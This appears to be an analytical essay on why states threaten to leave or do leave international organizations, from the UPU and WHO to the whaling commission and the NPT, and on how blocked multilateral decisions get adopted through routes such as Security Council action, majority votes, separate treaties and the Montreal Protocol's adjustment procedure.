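*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits up to 2022 among 198 countries and 534 organizations, based on news reports, archives and other records going back to 1914. It covers only organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. States chose to withdraw in 387 cases, or three to four times a year. In the other 101, the organization suspended a member, usually after a coup or some other setback to democracy, according to Good Authority's *Good to know*, which uses the same data.

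The researchers found no increase in withdrawals in recent years. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members or when they were losing power. A declining state has reason to bargain early, while its departure would still hurt the others. In earlier work on about 200 withdrawals since 1945, the same researchers found that nationalism was not the main cause.

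Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. Good Authority reports that states wanted to negotiate change in two-thirds of withdrawals, and that half of the states that withdrew later returned. Other states leave for reasons that no concession would address, as Canada did when it left several organizations in the early 2010s to save money.

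Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 withdrawal threats and over 50 exits since 1945 in regional organizations such as the European Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council. If every exit followed one of these threats, states carried out roughly 40% of them, but the share is lower if some states left without warning. It may still be higher than the 10% implied by the other estimate, though researchers may define threats differently.

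These figures don't measure how often threats work. A state may not carry out a threat because it got what it wanted, because it was bluffing or because a new government lost interest. Even when change follows a threat, the threat may not have caused it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that NATO members sped up their plans to spend 2% of national income on defence after President Trump threatened to leave in 2018, but the members had agreed on that target in 2014 and their spending was already rising.

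News reports also miss threats that governments make in private. These may succeed more often than public threats, because other members can give way without appearing to surrender. To measure the effect of threats, researchers would have to compare demands backed by a threat with similar demands made without one.

Panke and colleagues also did exploratory case studies of how organizations responded. Threats and exits influenced reform, but so did outside events and how power and preferences were distributed among members. The organizations often became stronger, which may not be what the member making the threat wanted.

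The book *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* (2025) traces threats to withdraw partly to members that lack influence or lose under majority voting. Members that can block decisions have less need to threaten to leave, but a credible threat can give other members a kind of informal veto.

### New postal rates in less than a year

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), a UN agency with 192 members, sets the fees that post offices pay each other to deliver foreign mail. Under a system dating from 1969, developing countries paid less than rich ones. As online shopping grew, sellers in China could send small parcels to American customers very cheaply. American officials estimated that this cost the US Postal Service $170 million to $300 million a year (Dobush, 2018, *Trump’s Latest Salvo in His Trade War With China?*).

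On 17 October 2018, the Universal Postal Union (UPU) received notice that the United States would leave in a year. The White House said it would negotiate in the meantime and was "prepared to rescind the notice" if the talks succeeded. It wanted the United States to set its own delivery rates by January 2020.

Eight days later, one of the UPU's governing bodies fast-tracked the subject. Such reforms normally take a full four-year cycle between congresses, according to the UPU's *Factsheet* (2019), but members finished this one in less than a year. They held an extraordinary congress in Geneva in September 2019, only the third in the union's history.

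On the first day, members voted by secret ballot on whether to let every country set its own rates immediately, as the United States preferred. They rejected the option by 78 votes to 57, with nine abstentions, according to CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019). The next day, they adopted a compromise by acclamation. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of mail a year could set their own rates from July 2020, and all others from January 2021. The agreement limited annual increases and protected countries that sent very little mail.

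Peter Navarro, head of the American delegation, said the mail delivery reform deal included payouts of $40 million over five years but would save $300 million to $500 million, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in *International postal group accepts mail delivery reform*. The United States revoked its notice of withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union (UPU) in a letter dated 10 October, a week before the withdrawal would have taken effect, according to the UPU's *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union* (2019).

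The other members had good reason to concede. AP's *Postal union set to accept reform to quash US walkout threat* reports that the UPU's head, Bishar Hussein, had warned that an American departure would "completely shut down" the traditional system of delivering bulky letters. Conceding was less disruptive. A Chinese official expected his country's fees to almost triple, but he thought the overall effect would be small because China would also receive more. Members could also adjust the rates, dates and thresholds until everyone accepted the package. Postponing the decision past 17 October would not have helped keep the United States in.

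The threat may have sped up this reform more than it caused it. The 57 votes for the more radical option suggest that many members already wanted change.

### Waiting for an election at the WHO

On 18 May 2020, Trump wrote to the head of the WHO, threatening to make his freeze on American funding permanent and reconsider membership unless the agency committed to major improvements within thirty days. He complained at length about the WHO's handling of Covid-19 and its relations with China, but did not specify which improvements would be enough. Eleven days later, he announced that the United States was ending its relationship with the WHO.

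The WHO's members had little chance to concede anything. On 19 May, the World Health Assembly asked for an independent evaluation of the international response to the pandemic. The sponsors of this request had drafted it before Trump wrote his letter, so it was not a reply to him, but it postponed any judgment on the WHO's conduct, as a reply might have done.

The United States gave formal notice in July, to take effect a year later. Trump lost the election in November, and Joe Biden revoked the notice on his first day in office, so the other members kept the United States without agreeing to Trump's terms.

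On 20 January 2025, four years after Biden halted the first US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), Trump ordered a second. His order listed several grievances, including the size of American dues compared with China's, but set no terms for staying. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, when the United States still had not paid its dues for the previous two years. By then, members had cut the WHO's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

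It is impossible to say whether reform in 2020 could have prevented this, because the United States had never made clear what it would accept. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that its departure may have helped the remaining members agree on the Pandemic Agreement. That may be true of the main text, but the other members could not settle the annex even after the American negotiators left the talks.

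### Japan and the whaling ban

Japan has threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission (IWC) more than once. In 1959, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands were unhappy with their whaling quotas. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Japan and Britain dropped their threats after the IWC adjusted its policies, while the Netherlands left and came back three years later. The main dispute was over how to divide the catch, so changing the quotas could satisfy an unhappy member.

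By 1982, most members wanted to stop commercial whaling, so they adopted a moratorium and promised to review it by 1990. Scientists then developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the IWC accepted in 1994, but members never agreed on the inspection rules needed to use it. Japan continued to hunt under an exception for scientific research.

In September 2018, Japan asked the International Whaling Commission to create a committee on sustainable whaling and ease the voting rule for catch limits, which require a three-quarters majority. Japan's delegate warned that the country might have to reconsider its membership. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan gave notice in December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

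The threat was credible, but it gave Japan little leverage. To keep Japan in, opponents of whaling would have had to weaken a ban that many of them regarded as the IWC's main achievement. They also had less to lose from Japan's departure than the postal union's members had from America's. Outside the IWC, Japan could no longer use the research exception, and it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, which its opponents had wanted for years.

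Another review was unlikely to keep Japan from leaving, because Japan had already waited through three decades of reviews. A promise to revisit a question makes a member less likely to leave only if the member still believes the answer might change.

### North Korea's unfinished notice

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two North Korean sites that might have shown how much plutonium the country had produced. On 12 March, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal, citing the inspections and American military exercises with South Korea.

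In May, the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. The United States opened direct talks, and on 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect. Under an agreement in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. It did not have to accept the disputed inspections until much of the reactor project was complete.

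The agreement was part concession and part deferral. The freeze lasted eight years, which benefited other countries, but it left open how much plutonium North Korea already had. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme and the fuel deliveries stopped.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. Some lawyers argue that it had to give a new three-month notice. The treaty's parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

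The United States revoked its notice of withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union, but in 1993 North Korea only suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By its own reading of the treaty, North Korea could therefore leave at any time with a day's warning. The other parties had delayed its exit but would have almost no time to respond when it left.

### The League of Nations inquiry into Manchuria

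In September 1931, Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. China appealed to the Council of the League of Nations, which needed unanimity for most decisions. In October, thirteen members voted to ask Japan to withdraw its troops by a fixed date. Japan blocked the decision by voting against it.

On 10 December, the Council unanimously agreed to an inquiry that Japan had proposed. A commission led by Lord Lytton, a British peer, travelled to the region and published its report early the following October. By then, Japan had set up a new state in Manchuria, Manchukuo, and formally recognized it.

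The inquiry gave Japan a reason to stay in the League before the League reached a verdict, but the delay helped Japan far more than China. In the calculation above, postponing harms the other members. Here, China suffered most of that harm, while the governments most anxious to keep Japan in the League lost much less.

China had moved the dispute to a procedure that excluded the parties' votes, so Japan could no longer block a decision. On 20 February 1933, the Japanese cabinet decided to leave the League if its Assembly adopted a report based on Lytton's findings. Four days later, 42 members voted for the report and only Japan voted against. The report called on members not to recognize Manchukuo but imposed no sanctions. Japan's delegation walked out, and the government gave notice of withdrawal in March.

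The other members could have kept Japan in the League by accepting its conquest of Manchuria, but this would have undermined the League's purpose of protecting members from attack. The League's inquiry did not change what either side would accept, so it mostly delayed the choice by about fourteen months.

### How notice periods and exit clauses change the bargaining

Once a member gives notice of withdrawal, it will leave when the notice period ends unless someone acts. This gives a previously open-ended threat a deadline and makes deferral riskier for the other members.

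| Notice | Period required | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, League of Nations, 1933 | Two years | Took effect in March 1935 |
| North Korea, NPT, 1993 | Three months | Suspended after all but one day, then resumed in 2003 |
| United States, UPU, 2018 | One year | Revoked with a week left |
| Japan, IWC, 2018 | Until 30 June, if given by 1 January | Took effect in June 2019 |
| United States, WHO, 2020 | One year | Revoked by a new president after six months |
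| United States, WHO, 2025 | One year | Took effect in January 2026 |

Most organizations require six months to a year's notice before a member withdraws, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. They advise the remaining members to use that time to consider reforms already under discussion, rather than treat the departure as final. The Universal Postal Union did this successfully. The League of Nations had a two-year notice period, but by then Japan was no longer asking for anything the other members could offer.

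A long notice period makes it easier for other members to wait for a change of government in the country threatening to leave, as the WHO's members did in 2020. This weakens the threat, because they may refuse to concede until they know who will be in power when the notice expires. A very short period avoids this problem but leaves less time to negotiate a deal that everyone would prefer.

Exit clauses can also make it easier for states to join. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that they give weaker states some bargaining power, because a legal way out makes a threat to leave more credible. Organizations that decide by majority or weighted voting are more likely to have such clauses than those that need unanimity, which is consistent with governments wanting protection against being outvoted. But a small state's credible threat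 may still achieve little if its departure would hardly affect the others. Drafters of AI treaties also have to decide how easy leaving should be.

If a founding treaty has no exit clause, a state can still leave if all parties agree. It may also be able to argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, as grounds for leaving. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave. According to Good Authority, no organization is known to have refused to let a member go.

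### What leaving costs the member

A state that leaves loses its vote and its share of what the organization provides, and it may also look less reliable. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that after a country left, firms that rate political risk were more likely to downgrade it, other governments were less likely to sign treaties with it, and it was less likely to win an elected seat on the Security Council.

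These costs make a threat to withdraw less believable, since the other members know that leaving would also hurt the member making it. For the same reason, a government that does leave probably means what it says. Some of these costs matter less to powerful states. The United States, for example, has a permanent seat on the Security Council, so it cannot lose an election for one.

A withdrawal can hurt the members that stay as well as the one that leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that organizations usually survive a withdrawal, but that collapse becomes more likely when a founding member leaves. Other members may also follow a powerful one out. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017, though they may have had the same complaints as Britain rather than been influenced by its departure.

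### After the American exits of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Good Authority reports that only six meet the exit data's definition of a formal organization. Most of the others outside the UN are forums, coalitions, funds or programmes. Some UN bodies on the list, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up.

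Six would still be a sharp increase. The United States had previously left 18 formal organizations in total, and never more than two in a year. Some of the new exits may not happen, because many organizations have waiting periods during which the United States could change its mind.

The announcement makes later American threats to withdraw more credible in one respect, since a government that has left many bodies is more likely to leave another. But the announcement described the bodies as contrary to American interests and included no offer to stay in return for reforms, so other governments may doubt that a concession would keep the United States in.

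Suppose the exits raise the probability that the United States will leave after a refusal from 0.5 to 0.7, and the probability that it will leave after a concession from zero to 0.4. Conceding now reduces the chance of exit by only 0.3, compared with 0.5 before. If the other members would lose 10 from an exit, conceding is worth 3 to them instead of 5. A concession that means a loss of 4 is therefore no longer worthwhile, even though the threat to leave after a refusal has become more believable.

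The effect of a threat to withdraw should vary between organizations. The United States is staying in the UN, NATO and the World Bank, where it has a great deal of power. IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* adds that it remains in the World Trade Organization and the IMO because its economic interests are at stake. A threat to leave the UN would be hard to believe because the United States would lose its Security Council veto. Its threat to leave the UPU was easier to believe because it could set its own postal rates outside the organization.

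Other members may also expect a later US president to reverse a withdrawal. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under Ronald Reagan. It returned in 2003, left again in 2018, came back in 2023 and then announced a third departure, effective on 31 December 2026. If American policy changes this often, other members have reason to put off concessions until the next election.

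Postponing is still a gamble. In the first example, suppose an election has an even chance of removing the threat, and the others would concede if it did not. By postponing, they would then lose 4.8 on average, slightly less than by refusing but more than the 4 they would lose by conceding. They may still postpone if they doubt that the United States would stay after a concession.

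## How blocked decisions get made after all

An election in the blocking country can end a deadlock, and sometimes a shock removes the disagreement. Supporters of a binding decision have also taken a blocked text to a body that decides by vote, written a treaty without their opponents, or adopted a modest rule that includes a procedure for tightening it later.

### Resolution 1373 in five minutes

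On 28 September 2001, 17 days after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, the UN Security Council met for five minutes. According to the official record, *4385th meeting* (2001), all fifteen members voted for resolution 1373 without debate. They had already settled the text in private.

The UN Security Council used its Chapter VII powers to require every state to criminalize raising money for terrorism, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, and deny them safe haven. On other subjects, such as sharing intelligence and screening asylum seekers, it only called upon states to act. It also set up a committee of all Council members and asked every state to report to the committee within 90 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

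Earlier decisions under Chapter VII had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1373 set general rules with no end date, much as a treaty does. Several of the financial rules came from a treaty that the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. That treaty needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and had only four on the day of the attacks. In a single vote, the Council made some of the treaty's main provisions binding on all 189 countries then in the UN.

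In the example with members at 2, 5 and 9, a shock made the status quo worse but left the members' ideal rules unchanged. In September 2001, the status quo got worse and the permanent members' ideal rules probably also moved closer together. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya and China faced unrest in Xinjiang, so both could expect more sympathy for their own campaigns if the Council treated terrorism as a threat to everyone. Al-Qaeda had no ally on the Council. Only three governments had recognized the Taliban, who sheltered it in Afghanistan, and none of them was a member that year. The rule also put little burden on the members who voted for it, because the Council did not define terrorism and each government could decide whom the word covered.

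Other shocks have lacked some of these conditions. Covid-19 threatened every member too, but two permanent members argued over who was to blame for it. In April 1994, two weeks after the genocide in Rwanda began, the Council voted to cut the UN force there to about 270 people. The killing did not threaten any permanent member, and stopping it would have meant sending troops into danger.

Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and one on helping each other afterwards. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994. After a shock, governments seem to agree fastest on duties that place little burden on the necessary members, though two cases are weak evidence.

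The Security Council acted quickly in 2001, but the 174 states outside it had no vote on laws they would have to pass. The only reference to human rights in resolution 1373 concerns asylum seekers, in the part that calls upon states to act but does not require them to. In January 2003, the Council added that measures against terrorism must comply with human rights law. It agreed on a description of terrorist acts in October 2004, three years after requiring every country to punish them.

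### The Arms Trade Treaty

A few opponents can block a text in a conference that works by consensus, then lose heavily when another body votes on it. In 2006, UN members pledged to work towards binding standards for trade in conventional weapons. A negotiating conference in July 2012 ended without a treaty. A second ended on 28 March 2013, when its president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled that there was no consensus because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected.

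The General Assembly had already asked Woolcott to report back as soon as the conference ended, which gave supporters a quick way to put the same text to a vote. The Assembly adopted the text on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’ to Arms Trade*.

The treaty forbids a government from approving an arms transfer if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. For other exports, the government must first assess whether the weapons might undermine peace or help someone commit serious human rights violations.

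Putting the Arms Trade Treaty to a vote overcame the opposition of the three governments that had blocked it, but the 154 votes in favour did not oblige any state to join, including arms exporters that preferred to stay out. The treaty entered into force in December 2014, after fifty states had ratified it. China, India and Russia abstained. China joined in 2020, but India and Russia did not sign. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

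Supporters also had to vote on a text that contained the compromises they had made while seeking consensus. For example, ammunition is in a separate article with weaker duties. Chile's ambassador called the text a "minimum common denominator". Supporters could have reopened it after consensus failed, but they might have lost some of their 154 votes. Liechtenstein's delegate thought the extra months of talks had been useful because the compromise was still much stronger than the text members would have adopted in July 2012.

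Some opponents had serious complaints. Syria and Nicaragua objected that the treaty did not ban arms supplies to rebel groups, and Indonesia thought it favoured exporting countries over importing ones. Nicaragua also warned that a vote would waste the chance of a universal treaty. The abstentions and later refusals suggest this warning was partly right, but waiting for consensus would have let Iran, North Korea and Syria decide the outcome.

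### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

Supporters cannot use the General Assembly to get round a Security Council veto as easily, because the Assembly lacks the Council's power to bind members. The Assembly has nevertheless given itself two procedures for responding to vetoes.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution known as Uniting for Peace on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The Soviet Union had been boycotting the Security Council when the Council authorized force in Korea that summer, but it had since returned and could veto further action. Under the resolution, if a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures. These can include armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and so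 can the Council by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed.

In October 1956, Britain and France vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on the fighting over the Suez Canal, which they were about to join. The next day, seven of the Council's eleven members voted to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, a decision Britain and France could not veto. Within a week, the Assembly created the first armed UN peacekeeping force. The Assembly needed Egypt's consent to send the troops there, and American financial pressure did more than the Assembly's votes to make Britain and France withdraw.

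In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that members had to help pay for that force, because the Assembly's power to apportion expenses is binding, but that only the Security Council could order coercive action. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay their share of the disputed costs.

After Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Security Council called another emergency session of the General Assembly. On 2 March, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw its forces. Russia did not comply, and the Assembly could not impose sanctions or require other countries to do so.

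That April, the Assembly adopted the second procedure without a vote. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must call a debate on it within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the situation. The debate is automatic, although UN News' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* describes it as a meeting that member states can request. The permanent member's diplomats must listen to the other 192 governments' opinions of the veto, but they do not have to answer. The prospect of a debate has not obviously deterred the permanent members, given how often they used the veto in 2024.

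### Treaties without the main military powers

Governments that are repeatedly blocked under consensus can leave and write their own treaty. This makes sense only if the treaty would be useful without the governments that refuse to join. Landmines met that condition better than most weapons, because they keep killing people in the country where armies lay them. A country that gives up mines protects its own farmers even if its rivals keep theirs.

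The CCW's first review conference ended on 3 May 1996 with tighter restrictions on mines but no ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall widespread dismay at the result. In October, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted to go further. At the closing session, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called on them to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria's delegation had already brought a draft, according to the United Nations (2010).

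A core group that included Canada, Norway, Mexico and South Africa then organized the talks. In December 1996, the General Assembly backed the aim of a binding ban by 155 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, states could make decisions by a two-thirds vote.

In Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions to the mine ban, including one for the Korean peninsula, and some of its allies were willing to support part of the request. But according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, delegates said in the corridors that there was no point in diluting the text because even a much weaker one would not attract China or Russia. The delegates kept the ban complete. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009) puts the number of governments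 that signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December at 122.

The CCW parties reached a similar deadlock over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. In November 2006, 27 states proposed a mandate to negotiate an instrument. The United States blocked the proposal with British support, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, published by Article 36, which campaigned for a ban. According to the United Nations, the parties instead decided to convene a meeting of experts "as a matter of urgency" to discuss how existing law applied. Mexico called the meeting's mandate inadequate but did not want to block consensus the way other delegations had, according to Reaching Critical Will, another campaign group.

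On the same day, Norway announced that it would start separate talks. Some 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008, according to *The 2008 Cluster Munitions Convention*. They included Britain, which had changed its position during the talks.

The separate talks also changed the American position. Article 36 reports that in 2007 the United States, reacting to Norway's initiative, asked for the CCW negotiating mandate it had helped to block a year earlier. Voeten's work on outside options would predict this shift, except that here the smaller states had the credible alternative. By then, most of them no longer needed the CCW. When its parties considered a weaker protocol in 2011 that would have allowed some cluster munitions, many of the states that had accepted the full ban rejected it, and it failed.

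### Whether the outsiders changed

Parties to the two treaties have mostly done what they promised. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks under the Mine Ban Treaty, more than 55 million mines in total. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 parties to the other convention have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, and that no party is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred any since it joined. Both organizations belong to the campaigns behind the treaties, but they also report violations by parties.

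Many of the countries with the largest armies never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The 35 states outside it include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a French news report. All 18 countries that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so are outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

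For about 25 years, the United States mostly acted as if it had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used landmines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, stopped producing them, and paid for more demining than any other country. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them. Campaigners argue that the treaties banning these weapons created a stigma that affects even governments that reject the treaties.

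More recent evidence suggests that this restraint depended on having little need for the weapons. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and then sent landmines too. In December 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere. Israel has resumed producing cluster munitions under a contract with the Pentagon. In August 2026, the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026).

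Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party. Casualty totals do not show how many people would have been hurt without the treaties, and the 55 million mines that were destroyed can no longer injure anyone. But the states that gave up their mines may have been the ones least likely to lay them.

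### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

A treaty that binds only willing states is harder to keep for a member that borders a threatening non-member. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. At least 47 other countries condemned its decision.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then gave notice on 27 June that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five cited the threat from Russia. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025 and the other two early in 2026. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

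Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. This stops governments from abandoning the ban when they most want to use mines, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave before a war starts. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing. The other parties answered that the treaty does not allow suspension, but Ukraine has continued to produce and use mines, including 3D-printed ones that it drops from drones.

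At their meeting that December, the parties expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The treaty still has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined after the withdrawals began. But the countries that left include all the European Union members bordering Russia, where the ban was most likely to be tested.

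### How the ozone treaties grew stricter

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required governments to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and to take general measures to protect it, but did not require them to cut any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments added the Montreal Protocol, under which each party would reduce its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, in stages to 50% of the 1986 level. The Protocol's original text is on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database.

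Half was too little to let the ozone layer recover, but negotiators had written in a way to tighten the rule. For chemicals already on the protocol's lists, the parties can change the size and timing of the cuts by what the protocol calls an adjustment:

1. Panels of experts review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends out any proposed adjustment at least six months before the parties meet.
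3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may decide by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, according to the amended text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry.
4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and takes effect six months after formal notice, under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol On Substances That Deplete*.

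Under MARPOL's tacit acceptance procedure, a government can opt out of an amendment by objecting to it. A party to the Montreal Protocol can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the treaty. Adding a new chemical to the Protocol, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties used this procedure quickly. In London in June 1990, they adjusted the limit for CFCs to zero from 2000 and agreed to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, according to the text reproduced by the US Marine Mammal Commission. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. The Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

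This procedure solves a problem from the earlier example, in which the member at 9 rejects a weak rule because the member at 2 would block any attempt to tighten it. If a two-thirds vote can tighten the rule later, the member at 9 can accept a weak one now. The member at 2 then has a reason to refuse the procedure, so the negotiators included protection for members in its position. Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the largest users could together block an adjustment. The 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but each government has bargained knowing that the others could outvote it.

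### Why the reluctant states joined

The holdouts had different reasons to join. American companies had already lost most of the aerosol market when the United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978. They expected more regulation at home and preferred rules that would also apply to their foreign competitors. Some, notably DuPont, were well placed to sell the substitutes. The European Community, whose producers exported a large share of their output, opposed deep cuts for longer and settled on a 50% cut as a compromise.

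The negotiators let the Soviet Union add the output of factories under construction in its five-year plan to its 1986 baseline, provided it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below 0.5 kilograms a person (*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, University of Oslo). Japan wanted to protect a solvent that its electronics industry needed. The limits applied to a group of CFCs, weighted by the damage each one does, so Japan could cut the solvent less if it cut other CFCs more.

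The protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from these countries within a year of the protocol's entry into force. They later stopped exporting CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country gains 3 units a year by staying out but loses 0.1 units in trade for every country that joins. It is better off staying out when there are 10 parties, because it loses only 1 unit, but better off joining when there are 40, because it would lose 4. Each new member therefore makes joining more attractive to the remaining countries, whereas in most environmental agreements it makes staying out more attractive, because non-members can benefit from the members' efforts.

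The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India did not consider that enough. At the London meeting in 1990, richer parties agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They planned to provide $160 million over three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

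This timing suggests that the money mattered, but the trade restrictions were starting in the same years and substitutes were getting cheaper, so no one can say how much each contributed. Parties have hardly had to use the restrictions, because every UN member eventually joined. If the threat of restrictions persuaded countries to join, it would have left few cases of enforcement to study.

Starting with a weak rule did have disadvantages. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and more built up each year that the limits stayed modest. The United Nations (2018) did not expect the ozone layer to recover until around the middle of this century. Richer countries also paid for the fund. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties did not agree to reduce them until 2016.

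Governments used the same two-step design for climate change as for ozone, with a general convention in 1992 and binding targets for richer countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Unlike the ozone agreement, Kyoto did not include trade restrictions or allow a vote to tighten the targets for everyone. Ozone-depleting chemicals were also easier to regulate, because a small number of companies made them and could soon sell substitutes. A framework convention by itself only commits governments to keep negotiating, so its effect depends on the rules they adopt later.

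### Reach and speed compared

The table shows whether each decision bound the states that create most of the risk and how long it took. Both periods run from the starting point in the second column.

| Decision | Starting point | Adopted after | In force after | Did it bind the states that create most of the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | Attacks of September 2001 | 17 days | 17 days | Yes, along with every other UN member |
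| Arms Trade Treaty | Blocked in March 2013 | 5 days | 21 months | Some: Britain, France and Germany, later China, but not the United States or Russia |
| Mine Ban Treaty | CCW conference of May 1996 | 16 months | 34 months | Mostly not |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | CCW conference of November 2006 | 18 months | 44 months | Mostly not |
| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention of March 1985 | 30 months | 45 months | Yes, though China and India joined only after 1990 |

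The figures depend on the start dates chosen. The Arms Trade Treaty took more than six years from the 2006 pledge, and governments had been discussing landmines and ozone for years before the dates in the table. All five cases ended in a decision, so they do not show how often each route fails.

A legally binding decision does not ensure that governments comply. Resolution 1373 bound every government, including some that continued to shelter armed groups, and Ukraine is still legally a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. The parties to the ozone treaty could check compliance more easily because they knew which factories made the chemicals.

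The two weapons treaties took little more than half as long to write as the Montreal Protocol, mainly because their supporters stopped trying to satisfy the United States, Russia and China. The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, though with a similar gap in membership. Such a treaty would suit them if they mainly wanted to restrain one another or establish a standard, but much less if they mainly feared the countries that would stay out.

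The Montreal negotiators used the extra time to bargain with the countries that made and used the chemicals. They offered the Soviet Union concessions on its factories and Japan concessions on its solvent. Within three years, the parties had also offered China and India a fund, while making it steadily more expensive for any country to stay out. Supporters of the other treaties had much less to offer Russia or the United States, and no comparable way to make staying out expensive.

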